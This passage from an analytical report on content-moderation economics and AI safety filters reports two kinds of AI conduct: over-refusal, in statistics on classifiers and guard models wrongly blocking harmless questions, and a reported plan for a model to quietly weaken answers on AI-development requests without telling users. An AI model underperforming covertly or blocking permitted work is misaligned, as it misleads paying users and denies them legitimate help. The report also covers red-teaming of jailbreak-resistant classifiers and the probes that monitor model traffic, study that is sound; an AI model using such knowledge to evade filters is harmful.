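An hour is equally tiring on either task, so a worker spends it on the one that pays more. If the employer can't measure the second task, the pay rate for it, w₂, is zero, and any bonus on the first task leads the worker to put all their effort there. Holmstrom and Milgrom's example is a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and writing. Even though test scores are easy to measure, a fixed salary can work better than a bonus, as long as teachers do some of both kinds of work without a bonus.

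Suppose a manager judges a safety team on cost per decision, and the team reviews 1,000 flagged conversations a day. 990 of them take 30 seconds each, and the other ten take half an hour each because someone has to read weeks of messages to tell whether a user is in danger. The day's work takes a little over 13 hours. If the team spends only 30 seconds on each of the ten hard cases, the work takes about eight hours and cost per decision falls by 37%. The team looks more efficient to its manager, and nobody records what it missed. Looking for harmful conversations that the filter never flagged would raise cost per decision even more than careful review does, since most of that time would produce no decisions.

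Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. A company could reward one team for keeping the cost of each decision low and pay another a fixed salary to search for misses. It could also make misses easier to measure by planting known harmful requests and counting how many get through.

Economists also use "crowding out" for a change in people's motives. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) describes a group of day-care centres in Israel where some parents collected their children late, so a teacher had to stay behind. According to their 1998 draft, Gneezy and Rustichini recorded late arrivals for four weeks and then introduced a fine that lasted twelve weeks. Lateness rose significantly and did not fall when the fine ended. A common explanation is that parents who had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting came to see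 the extra time as something they could buy.

In the teacher example nobody's motives change, so effort should return to the neglected task once the bonus ends. Likewise, a company whose safety team is only following its bonus can fix the problem by changing what it measures. The day-care parents, however, did not go back to their old behaviour when the fine ended. If reviewers have come to see a difficult case as an expense rather than a person in trouble, a new measure may not be enough. The day-care study is at most an analogy, because it concerns parents and fines, not professionals and targets.

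### Experiments with real users

Liu and colleagues assume that extreme posts put readers off. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, tested how people react when such posts disappear. They recruited 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, mostly through Twitter advertisements, to install a browser extension. For a random group of them, the extension hid text that a classifier rated as toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to make people want to leave a discussion. It hid about 7% of posts and comments over six weeks, and the researchers did not tell users when the hiding started.

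These users spent 9% less time on Facebook, a drop of 1.3 minutes a day, and saw 27% fewer advertisements there and 6% fewer on Twitter. They spent 22% more time on other websites, mainly other social media. Their own posts became 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues conclude that platforms face a trade-off between reducing toxicity and keeping people engaged.

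This is some evidence against a theory in which milder feeds attract users, but it does not refute it. The experiment changed the feeds of people who already used these platforms heavily, so it could not include anyone whom toxic posts had driven away. In the theory, those are the people moderation brings back. The researchers also estimate that the whole experiment reduced advertising revenue by only $440.

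Giving less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post very frequently may avoid the trade-off. Northwestern University (2026) reports on an eight-week experiment with 2,000 Bluesky users in which one of the feeds did this. That feed reduced exposure to toxic material, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before. However, enjoyment is not the same as time spent on the platform, which is what advertisers pay for.

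*The Economics of Content Moderation* (Jiménez-Durán, 2021) describes an experiment on 6,000 hateful tweets, nearly all containing slurs about disability. Jiménez-Durán reported a random half of them to Twitter, which raised the chance that Twitter removed a tweet within three weeks by 1.4 percentage points, from about 2% to 3.5%. Reporting did not make the users who posted the tweets less active or less hateful. The people they had replied to spent about 10% more time on Twitter, and 13% more when the tweet was an attack.

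That is a surprisingly large effect from so few removals. Twitter also told Jiménez-Durán that it had found violations in another 6.6% of the reported accounts, where he could see no penalty. If there were no other penalties, each would have had to more than double the target's time on Twitter to raise the average by 10%. He thinks Twitter penalised more accounts than it told him about, which would make the figure more plausible, but the true effect may also be smaller than 10%.

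The two experiments are compatible if toxic posts attract onlookers but repel the people they target. A platform that moderates for profit would then act against attacks on its active users and leave alone the quarrels that other people like to watch.

Time spent is a poor guide to whether users are better off. Jiménez-Durán told half of 3,000 Twitter users that the platform acted on 3.6% of hateful tweets and the other half that it acted on 9.1%, using two definitions of hate speech so that both figures were true. Both groups wanted about $34 to give up social media for a week. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) hid toxic posts from some of 664 users for six weeks. Those users' symptoms of anxiety and depression worsened by 0.15 standard deviations, while hiding random harmless posts had no such effect. They also became lonelier,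 possibly because many of the hidden posts came from people they knew. The study measured the effect on people who read toxic posts, not how much moderation helps people outside the platform whom those posts put in danger.

### Who pays for safety when one company builds on another's AI

Many chatbots involve two companies, one that develops the AI and one that adapts it for customers. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, ask how the two divide the work of making the product safe. In their simplest model, the developer spends c₀β₀² to bring the product to safety level β₀. The adapting company then spends c₁(β₁ − β₀)² to raise safety to β₁. Customers pay rβ₁, and the two companies share this revenue.

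Suppose r is 2, both cost constants are 1 and the companies split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each adds 0.5, and the product reaches a safety level of 1. A regulator then requires the specialist, but not the developer, to reach at least 0.9. The developer can stop spending on safety, because the specialist will have to reach 0.9 anyway. This costs the developer 0.1 in revenue and saves it 0.25. The specialist complies because it still makes a small profit, and the product ends up less safe than without the rule. Requiring the developer to reach 0.5 would prevent this. Laufer and colleagues also let the companies bargain over the split, and find that weak rules for specialists alone backfire in a wide range of settings.

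*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that serves several competing firms, such as travel agencies with customer service bots. The firms suffer when a bot gives bad legal advice or insults someone, but the provider doesn't. The provider still has a reason to spend on safety, because it can charge more for a safer AI. But it has to bargain over the fee, so it keeps only part of the value it creates. If the two sides have equal bargaining power and the firms pay a flat subscription, the provider receives about 50 cents of each dollar of value its safety work creates for them. This falls to about 43 cents when there are five firms with fairly similar products and they pay per token, because the higher price per use makes them use the AI less. The provider may therefore spend too little on safety. The firms generally spend more on it than would maximise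 the industry's profit, because each wants an advantage over its rivals.

In Tsoy's theory, rules for the firms never reduce anyone's spending on safety, although very strict ones could stop firms from using AI at all. Neither this result nor that of Laufer and colleagues is much help in understanding the worst dangers, because Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and Laufer and colleagues assume that customers pay more for a safer product. If the danger is to people who aren't customers, safety may bring in no revenue, and then neither company in Laufer and colleagues' theory would pay for it without a rule.

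Tsoy also treats safety as training, which a provider pays for once and which benefits every customer. An input filter, however, costs money on each request.

### Which assumptions hold for AI services

Liu and colleagues' theory centres on how removing one person's post from a social network makes the service better for others. Most chatbots lack this mechanism because their users don't read each other's conversations. If a chatbot company refuses to help a user build a weapon, it loses a satisfied customer without improving the service for anyone else. Its reasons for blocking must therefore come from costs, lawsuits, reputation or its own principles.

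This also changes which filters a company should want. In Liu and colleagues' model, a subscription platform always prefers a more accurate filter, partly because readers pay for a milder feed. Chatbot subscribers notice when a filter blocks their harmless questions, but not when it lets through someone else's dangerous one. Commercial pressure should therefore reduce false positives faster than false negatives. Anthropic's retrained biology classifier fits this pattern, but one case can't establish a trend, and Anthropic tolerated many false positives from the original classifier.

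Social media companies want people to stay as long as possible, because showing another post costs almost nothing. An AI company that charges a flat monthly fee pays for each answer, so it gains from subscribers who ask little. A fall in use like the one in the browser experiment would cost an advertising platform money but save the AI company some, provided people kept subscribing. Adding a cost per user to Liu and colleagues' formulas makes their subscription platform stricter. In the example above, a cost of 0.05 lowers its cut-off from 0.41 to 0.37.

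Subscribers can leave, however. *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* (2026) analyses a provider that sends each request to either a standard AI model or one that reasons for longer. A user who keeps getting poor answers may give up on the task and eventually cancel. A safety filter that sends blocked requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic's does, carries the same risk when it wrongly blocks a request.

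Businesses that put chatbots on their websites closely resemble Madio and Quinn's advertisers. They also pay for the service and fear embarrassment, so an AI company has a reason to remove what they object to even when users don't mind. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument also applies to AI companies without change, because it depends on what an employer can measure, not on who pays for the service.

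The claims that platforms moderate too much are the hardest to apply to AI because they don't count harm to people outside the platform. Liu and colleagues count benefits to users, and Madio and Quinn also count benefits to advertisers and the platform. By this standard, a social network is too strict if it removes more insults than its users would like, and so is a chatbot that refuses more questions about viruses than its users would like. But most of the people the chatbot's filter is meant to protect from a virus don't use the chatbot.

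## Laboratory tests of cheaper filters

If commercial pressure favours cheap filters, it matters what a filter loses when a company makes it cheaper. The best-documented case comes from Anthropic, which published tests of one filter system in 2025 and of a much cheaper successor in January 2026. Both systems are meant to stop people from using Anthropic's Claude models to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

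### The first version

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built two filters from a set of written rules, or "constitution". The rules list what to block, such as help with purifying restricted chemicals, and what to allow, such as explanations of school chemistry. A language model used the rules to generate a large set of example requests and answers, and the team trained the filters on these examples. The input filter checks requests, and the output filter scores an answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

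The prototype was designed to put protection first. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, a method that reliably gets past a model's safeguards across a whole field of dangerous questions. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours looking for one. None got answers to all ten test questions, even at half the detail an unprotected model gives. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product.

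The team then built the filters on a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and gave them a longer list of permitted topics. With rules that covered only chemical weapons, the new filters stopped 95% of a set of automated attacks, while Claude's own safety training stopped 14%. The new filters increased computing costs by 23.7% and the share of conversations in which Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points.

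Sharma and colleagues also compared filters of five sizes. At the same false positive rate, larger filters generally caught more attacks, so a company that simply swaps in a smaller filter should expect to lose some protection. The successor therefore had to save money in other ways.

### How the successor saves money

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, changed the design in three steps and paid people to attack each version.

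The researchers first replaced the two separate filters with an exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with the request. It costs 50% more to run than the old pair because a larger model now reads the answers.

The next design was a cascade, in which a small model checks every exchange and passes roughly 10% of them to the full classifier. The small model costs about a third as much to run per exchange. The total cost fell by a factor of 5.4, but a newer underlying model and better engineering account for a factor of three, so the cascade itself only roughly halved the cost. Because the small model reads ten times as many exchanges as the full classifier, it accounted for 77% of the remaining cost, and any further saving had to come from it.

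The third step replaced the small model with a *linear probe*. As Claude processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each token. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

p = σ(W·a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, W the list of weights, b a constant and σ a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Claude already computes the activations, so only the multiplication and addition are new. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate guard model with four billion parameters would need about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many. The probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger a block.

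On about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, the probe was more accurate than the small model from the cascade and almost as accurate as the full classifier. It also made different mistakes from the full classifier, so combining them worked better than using either alone. In the final design, the probe reads all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the full classifier. The system then judges those exchanges by a weighted average of the two scores. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions.

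### What the attackers found

The table gives the results for each version. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| Version | Computing cost (oldest = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
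| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version. Their one success took 30 hours, and nobody found a method that worked on all eight questions. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this version uses about 1% as much computing as Claude Opus 4, a large model. The share would be higher for a model that needs less computing.

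Few attempts succeeded. If the final version were no safer than the oldest one and every attempt had the same chance of working, testers would still have found at most one vulnerability about one time in seven. The evidence of improvement is stronger for the three newer versions combined, against which eight of 993,000 attempts succeeded. Chance alone would produce an improvement this large less than one time in twenty.

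Anthropic also changed the test conditions for the last two versions. It replaced half of the questions, raised the top reward and stopped charging attempts against testers' credits, which may have led testers to make more attempts per success. Expert attackers outside the reward programme also found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. It is fairly safe to conclude that a 96% cut in cost did not weaken protection, and protection likely improved.

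### Whether refusals fell from 0.38% to 0.05%

Anthropic describes the final refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38 percentage points. The arithmetic is right, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.38 points are the rise in refused conversations in a sample of 5,000, or about 19 conversations, caused by a filter that covered only chemical weapons. The 0.05% is the share of individual requests refused on a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in December 2025, and that filter covered all four kinds of weapon. A conversation can contain many requests, which gives a filter more chances to raise a false alarm.

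The teams also set their thresholds differently. Sharma and colleagues let their filters raise the refusal rate by up to half a percentage point on longer conversations from a public collection of chats. Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the old design with a limit of 0.1% on the same collection, and the rebuilt version refused 0.073% of real traffic. The tighter limit probably explains part of the gap between 0.38 and 0.073.

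Refusals fell by about a third compared with 0.073%. But when the 2025 team applied its improved method to all four kinds of weapon, the filters wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic, and the fall from that figure is 97%. The table is the fairest basis for comparison, although its rows come from different Claude models and different periods.

In the last step in the table, adding the probe cut computation by a factor of eight but raised refusals from 0.036% to 0.050%, or from 360 to 500 per million requests. Nearly all of these refusals must be false positives, because real attempts to build such weapons are very rare. Scientists probably get a disproportionate share of them, because the probe is weak on scientific questions.

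### A narrow harm, chosen in advance

Anthropic decided what the filter had to stop before it looked for savings. It set the cascade's first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks, which determined the cost. A company that starts from a fixed budget would have to flag only as many exchanges as it could afford to check and accept whatever the filter then missed.

The tests also suit this harm. Sharma and colleagues argue that building a weapon takes many steps and that a non-expert needs reliable, detailed help with almost all of them. In their simplified model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, so the chance of getting one at all ten steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. A filter that fails more often than it works can therefore still prevent most of the harm, which is why the later tests do not count an attack as a success if it gets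 five answers out of eight.

For other harms, one answer can be enough, such as a dose for a person planning suicide or an address for a stalker. A filter does not get repeated chances to stop these people, as it does when a harm requires many steps, and Anthropic's tests did not cover such requests. Companies also have the most to lose from missing requests related to weapons of mass destruction, so the successor's results cannot settle whether financial motives support harm prevention or displace it.

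### Filters built for speed

An input filter that runs before the model delays every request, so some developers begin their design with a time limit. In *COGNIT-Guard*, Chen (2026) designed a filter for services that typically allow less than 50 milliseconds per check. Chen chose a separate filter over a probe for two reasons. A probe needs access to the model's internal activations, which a business that rents its model usually lacks. It also cannot run until the model has begun processing the request, so it cannot avoid that initial computation.

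COGNIT-Guard is a cascade. A simple statistical program on an ordinary processor judges each request and sends the uncertain ones to a 322-million-parameter model on a specialised chip. The threshold for doing so is the one that minimises

error rate + γ × share of all requests wrongly flagged

while keeping the average time within the limit. Because γ is greater than 1, a false positive counts more than twice as much as a miss. In *Safety-Flag*'s formula, by contrast, the extra weight falls on misses.

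Chen tested the filter on Chinese questions about law and compliance, where harmless questions often contain alarming words. On 607 new questions, the larger model alone wrongly flagged 0.42% of the harmless ones and missed 1.63% of the violations. Chen also varied how many requests reached the larger model, using slightly more questions. The misses below follow from the accuracy figures.

| Requests sent to the larger model | False positives | Misses |
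|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 of 238 (0.4%) | 6 of 397 (1.5%) |
| 34% | 0 of 238 | 9 of 397 (2.3%) |
| 8% | 6 of 238 (2.5%) | 11 of 397 (2.8%) |

Misses rose as the larger model checked less, though the counts are small. Chen chose the threshold in the last row for live use. The average check then took 42 milliseconds, but one in twenty took more than 76.

The filter did far worse outside its field. On 2,100 general safety questions, a version that Chen had retrained with some general examples got 65% right, while a filter that let everything through would have scored 67%. It wrongly flagged 19.84% of the safe questions, and the totals imply that it missed about two-thirds of the unsafe ones. The test used multiple-choice questions recast as yes-or-no judgements, which is awkward for a filter, but the drop is too large for the format alone to explain.

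In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) introduced LR-Guard, a faster version of their earlier guard model. The earlier model writes out the best case for a harmless reading of a request, then the best case for a harmful one, and compares the two, which takes 9.8 seconds per request on a high-end chip. LR-Guard learns to make the same comparison in 32 internal placeholders that it processes all at once. It takes half a second per request and is 19.4 times faster.

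Leaving out the written reasoning barely reduced accuracy. On a score that combines misses and false alarms, LR-Guard beat the slower model in six of nine tests. Its error rates are still high. One version wrongly flagged 6.1% of harmless prompts and missed 13.4% of harmful ones in a test drawn from the same collection as its training data. On a different collection, its false positive rate rose to 40%, and a version trained on other data missed 37% of harmful prompts in an unfamiliar test. The slower model scored about as badly in both of those tests, so the narrow training data are a more likely cause than the speed.

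The faster model lost some of its ability to explain its verdicts. LR-Guard can reconstruct its reasoning on request, but when one person checked 100 examples, the reconstructed reasoning reached a different conclusion from the filter's actual verdict in 15. A moderator handling an appeal would therefore sometimes read an argument for the opposite decision.

### Sending flagged requests to a weaker model

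Rerouting, like a cascade, reduces the harm from a false positive. The user gets an answer from a weaker model instead of a refusal, so the company can flag more requests.

Anthropic took this approach when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Its filters covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities. They sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Outside testers found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing, although Anthropic acknowledges that the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial.

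Early data showed rerouting in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure is not comparable with the weapons filter's 0.05% of requests, but the new filters clearly covered a much wider range of questions. Silicon Canals reported that the new filters rerouted routine questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines, prions and cancer. Anthropic writes that waiting for a more precise biology filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Rerouting therefore let the company start selling Fable 5 sooner, but it disadvantaged people with questions about biology.

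How much these users lose depends on what they ask. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5 scored only four points above Opus 4.8 on an independent index of general ability. Someone asking about mitochondria would hardly notice the difference, but a drug designer may be paying for Fable 5 because of it. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the conversation also stays with the weaker model until the user switches back, so one false positive can affect many later answers.

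For customers who pay by the token, the bill depends on when the filter acts and why:

| When the filter acts | What the customer pays |
|---|---|
| Before any output, for biology or AI development | Fable's charge for the request, plus the weaker model's answer |
| Before any output, for cybersecurity | The weaker model's answer only |
| Partway through an answer | Fable's charge for the request and the text so far, plus the weaker model's answer |

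At the launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a biology request of 6,000 tokens would cost 6 cents before the weaker model started its answer. Someone whose request looks like an attempt to extract the model's reasoning pays for the blocked request and gets no answer from either model. Developers who use Claude in their own software have to set up rerouting themselves, and Anthropic counts blocked requests against their usage limits.

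Switching models also costs extra because the new model must process the whole conversation again. A model stores its processed version of a conversation to avoid repeating that work at each turn, but another model cannot use the stored version. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* explains that the company refunds the extra charge when a customer retries a blocked Fable 5 request on another model.

In Levenson's calculation, a block saves the cost of an answer. When Anthropic reroutes a request, it still has to compute an answer, and it gives up some charges and pays out credits. But it sells the weaker model's answer, whereas a refusal would bring in nothing. Rerouting therefore makes sense as a way to keep customers and release a model early, but much less as a way to save computing.

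Anthropic at first treated requests about building advanced AI models differently. According to Willison, the technical document published with Fable 5 stated that the model would limit its effectiveness on such requests without telling the user. Customers would have paid Fable's prices for deliberately weakened answers. AI researchers objected, and some, including Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai, complained that the restriction would slow AI development. Within days, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic would make the rerouting visible. Secrecy would also have hurt the company, because users cannot report a false positive they don't know about.

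Rerouting a request to a weaker model prevents harm only if that model cannot cause the same harm. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that high-risk requests go to Opus 4.8 because it lacks the reasoning ability to complete them. Opus also has its own filters. This reasoning works for cyberattacks and weapons research, where the danger grows with the model's ability, but not for a user in a suicidal crisis. A weaker model can encourage self-harm just as easily and may be worse at recognising that the user is in danger.

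## Audits of what filters block and miss

Anthropic published detailed tests of its own weapons filter. For most other filters, the best public evidence comes from outside researchers. They usually cannot see how a filter works, so they send it text that people or AI models have labelled as harmful or harmless, and count the errors. Many of these audits cover hate speech, for which large labelled collections exist.

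### Five commercial services

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five filtering services with more than five million queries between March and August 2024. The services were one each from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, plus Perspective, a free tool from Google's sister company Jigsaw that scores comments for abuse. All the text was in English and came from four public collections.

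The table shows results for two of them, in which about half the text was hateful. Civil Comments contains fairly long comments, and its hate is mostly explicit. The Social Bias Inference Corpus focuses on stereotypes and insinuation. Prices are for 1,000 posts of up to 100 characters.

| Service | Price | Explicit hate: false positives | Explicit hate: missed | Implied hate: false positives | Implied hate: missed |
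|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | $0.10 | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google Natural Language | $0.50 | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | $0.40 | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32% | 42% |
| OpenAI Moderation | free | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | free | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55% |

All five services missed implied hate more often than explicit hate, and the two free ones missed over half of the implied hate. Amazon's service was the cheapest of the three paid ones and made the fewest errors overall on both collections, while Google's cost five times as much and flagged more than half of the harmless text. Perspective's good result on explicit hate may overstate its accuracy, because Jigsaw, which makes Perspective, also published Civil Comments.

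To find out what caused the errors, Hartmann and colleagues took thousands of sentences and changed only the group that each one mentioned. They then calculated

score with the majority group − score with the minority group

If a filter judges what a sentence says about people, regardless of who they are, its hate score should barely change with the group named. The word "gay" raised the score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. OpenAI's filter showed the least bias of this kind. In another test, Google's filter flagged 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people, only 200 of which were hateful.

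Words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" helped hateful sentences get past the filters. Two of the researchers read about 2,000 of the errors. Depending on the service, 6% to 9% of the false positives were counter-speech, meaning replies that challenge hate and often repeat its wording. Reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves, made up as much as 10%. The two researchers disagreed with some of the original labels and judged 7% to 12% of the supposed misses to be harmless, so the true miss rates are probably somewhat lower than those in the table.

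How often each error happens on a real website also depends on how common hateful comments are there, which an audit does not measure. Suppose a forum receives 10,000 comments, 200 of them hateful. At Amazon's rates for explicit hate, the filter would catch 184 of the hateful comments and wrongly flag 735 others. Only one flag in five would be correct, compared with more than nine in ten in the test.

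The rates also depend on the threshold, which the customer chooses. On a collection of mostly machine-written implied hate, Perspective missed 75% of the hateful sentences and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones. But it scored a randomly chosen hateful sentence above a randomly chosen harmless one 83% of the time, so a lower threshold would have caught many more hateful sentences. An audit of the service cannot show whether a website uses a lower threshold or sends borderline comments to a person.

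### Who is speaking

Filters on AI services also affect which stories people can write with them. In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024) tested five filtering services, four of them aimed at generative AI, on short posts and longer texts covering nine identity groups. The services were more likely to block harmless text when it concerned identity. They tended to flag text for reasons that followed stereotypes, treating text about disability as self-harm or a health matter, and text about religions other than Christianity as violent or hateful.

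An average error rate can hide a high error rate for one group. If 5% of a service's harmless traffic concerns that group, and the filter wrongly flags 10% of that traffic and about 0.5% of the rest, the overall false positive rate is only about 1%. A company that monitors only the overall rate would miss the problem.

Reclaimed slurs are an especially hard case, because the same word can be an insult or a sign of friendship. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked 21 people from Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities to judge 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs that target those groups. Agreement within each community was low, between 0.06 and 0.21 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means full agreement. The annotators also said whether they would report a post if its author belonged to the community and if the author did not.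 For two of the three slurs, Perspective's scores were closer to the answers for authors outside the community.

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, ran the same posts through Perspective and eight AI models, four of them built for moderation. According to the majority of annotators, about 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed way, so labeling every use as reclaimed would have been right about 59% of the time. Only two systems beat that, and only after Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the instructions. WildGuard, a guard model from the research institute Ai2, flagged every reclaimed post. Ai2 designed it for conversations with chatbots, so social media posts are an unfair test of it, but a small website looking for a free filter could easily use it on posts anyway.

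Almost every system did worst on the slur that targets Black people, where agreement with the annotators was at or below chance. The definitions improved ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google, more than any other system, but mainly by making it more lenient. Its average hate score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so it would also miss more real abuse. The definitions made two general-purpose models less accurate.

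A definition does not give a filter information about who wrote a post or who was meant to read it. Because the annotators disagreed so much, even a filter with that information would classify some posts in ways that people from the community would consider wrong.

### Guard models that block too much or too little

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested 18 guard models that anyone can download, with 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese. About 57% of the prompts were unsafe. Four AI models answered the prompts, and the guard models judged the answers too. The main measure was the F1 score:

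F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of flagged items that are unsafe, and R is the share of unsafe items that the filter flags. The best model on prompts was the eight-billion-parameter version of PolyGuard, from Carnegie Mellon University and Ai2. It wrongly flagged 9.1% of safe prompts and missed 9.6% of unsafe ones. The best model on answers was Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard, also with eight billion parameters. It wrongly flagged 14.8% of safe answers and missed 10.6% of unsafe ones.

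Many of the other models erred strongly in one direction. Wu and colleagues report which error dominated, and we can combine this with the F1 score to limit how large the error can have been. F1 lies between precision and recall, so if a model underblocks enough that its recall is lower than its precision, its recall must be below F1. Because precision cannot exceed 100%, recall must also be at least F1 / (2 − F1). For models that overblock, similar limits follow from F1 and the share of prompts that were unsafe.

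| Guard model | F1 on prompts | Main error on prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma, 2 billion parameters | 49 | Overblocks: flags at least 58% of safe prompts |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 60 | Overblocks: at least 45% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 70 | Overblocks: at least 34% |
| Llama Guard 1 | 40 | Underblocks: misses 60–75% of unsafe prompts |
| Llama Guard 4 | 67 | Underblocks: 33–50% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 73 | Underblocks: 27–42% |
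| NemotronGuard | 86 | Underblocks: 14–25% |
| WildGuard | 86 | Underblocks: 14–24% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 87 | Underblocks: 13–23% |
| PolyGuard, 8 billion | 91 | Balanced: flags 9.1% of safe, misses 9.6% of unsafe |

The other eight models scored between 48 and 88. Because more than half the prompts were unsafe, a filter that flagged everything would have scored about 70, higher than several of these models. Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 4 had similar scores, but one flagged more safe prompts and the other missed more unsafe ones. A company that switched to the one that flagged fewer prompts would get fewer complaints from users but miss more harm.

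TRACE may also make filters look better than they are. The safe prompts came from ordinary conversations with a chatbot, and the unsafe ones from a collection of deliberately harmful requests and attacks. A filter could tell many of them apart by style alone. Three AI models also voted on the labels, so some of the errors may be disagreements between AI models about borderline cases.

### Outside English

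Filters often do worse in languages other than English, but not always. Hartmann and colleagues cite earlier studies of languages such as Hindi and Arabic that often found weaker results than in English. In TRACE, however, 17 of the 18 guard models scored higher on Chinese prompts than on English ones. The two sets were not translations of each other, so the Chinese prompts may have been easier.

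The most detailed study of the causes concerns chat models' own refusals, not separate filters. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, put 315 requests in ten languages to models from five companies. They varied the models' settings to get 61 configurations, ran each request ten times and collected 1.9 million answers. They then modelled the probability of a safe answer as

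P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Here θ is how safely the model behaves in general, and δ is how much that changes in the given language. The request's difficulty has three parts: its difficulty in English (β), the difficulty the language adds to every request (γ), and the further difficulty the language adds to this one (τ). The factor α measures how sharply a request separates safer models from less safe ones, and σ again turns the result into a probability.

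English was the most dangerous language for 22 of the 61 configurations, including all those of DeepSeek and xAI's Grok. OpenAI's models were often most dangerous in Swahili or Javanese. Poor translation explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, although a few bad translations had large effects. One turned a request to "hot-wire a car" into a request to warm it. Native speakers also examined 30 well-translated requests with unusually large values of τ. In 12 of them, they found something foreign to the culture or a change in how threatening the request sounded.

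In languages with little training text, models were also more likely to refuse a request on one try and answer it on the next. If a filter's scores vary as much in those languages, more of them will fall on the wrong side of any threshold.

Local rules are a separate problem. For *BABELSAFE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 17 AI laws, draft laws and official guidelines from 13 jurisdictions, then had AI models extract safety rules from them and write test requests directly in each language. Some requests openly break or respect a rule. Others are disguised in professional or bureaucratic language, and the harmless versions mention dangerous things for a legitimate purpose.

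| Filter | Plain: unsafe caught | Plain: safe flagged | Disguised: unsafe caught | Disguised: safe flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 34% | 3% | 3% | 1% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 44% | 6% | 4% | 0% |
| PolyGuard | 67% | 22% | 21% | 2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, given the rule | 94% | 27% | 72% | 0% |
| BabelGuard, 1.5 billion | 83% | 13% | 57% | 5% |
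| BabelGuard, 7 billion, given the rule | 99% | 6% | 97% | 19% |

Zhao and colleagues built the two BabelGuard models and trained them on requests generated in the same way as the test requests, which gives the models an advantage. OpenAI's free filter did so badly partly because it checks for a fixed list of harms, while some of the rules cover matters such as how companies develop and deploy AI. Its average F1 score was 57 on six older multilingual tests with more conventional categories. The results in the table therefore measure how well a filter's categories match local rules as much as how well it handles the language.

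### Cheap words, expensive context

Many of these errors may occur because words are easier to check than intent. The words are in the text that the filter already has, while intent often depends on who is speaking, to whom, and what came before. Training can also teach a filter to rely on words. In one of the collections that Hartmann and colleagues used, 85% of the sentences with a neutral word for a minority group were hateful. A filter trained on such data can reduce its errors by treating the word itself as a warning sign, but it will then flag harmless sentences that contain the word.

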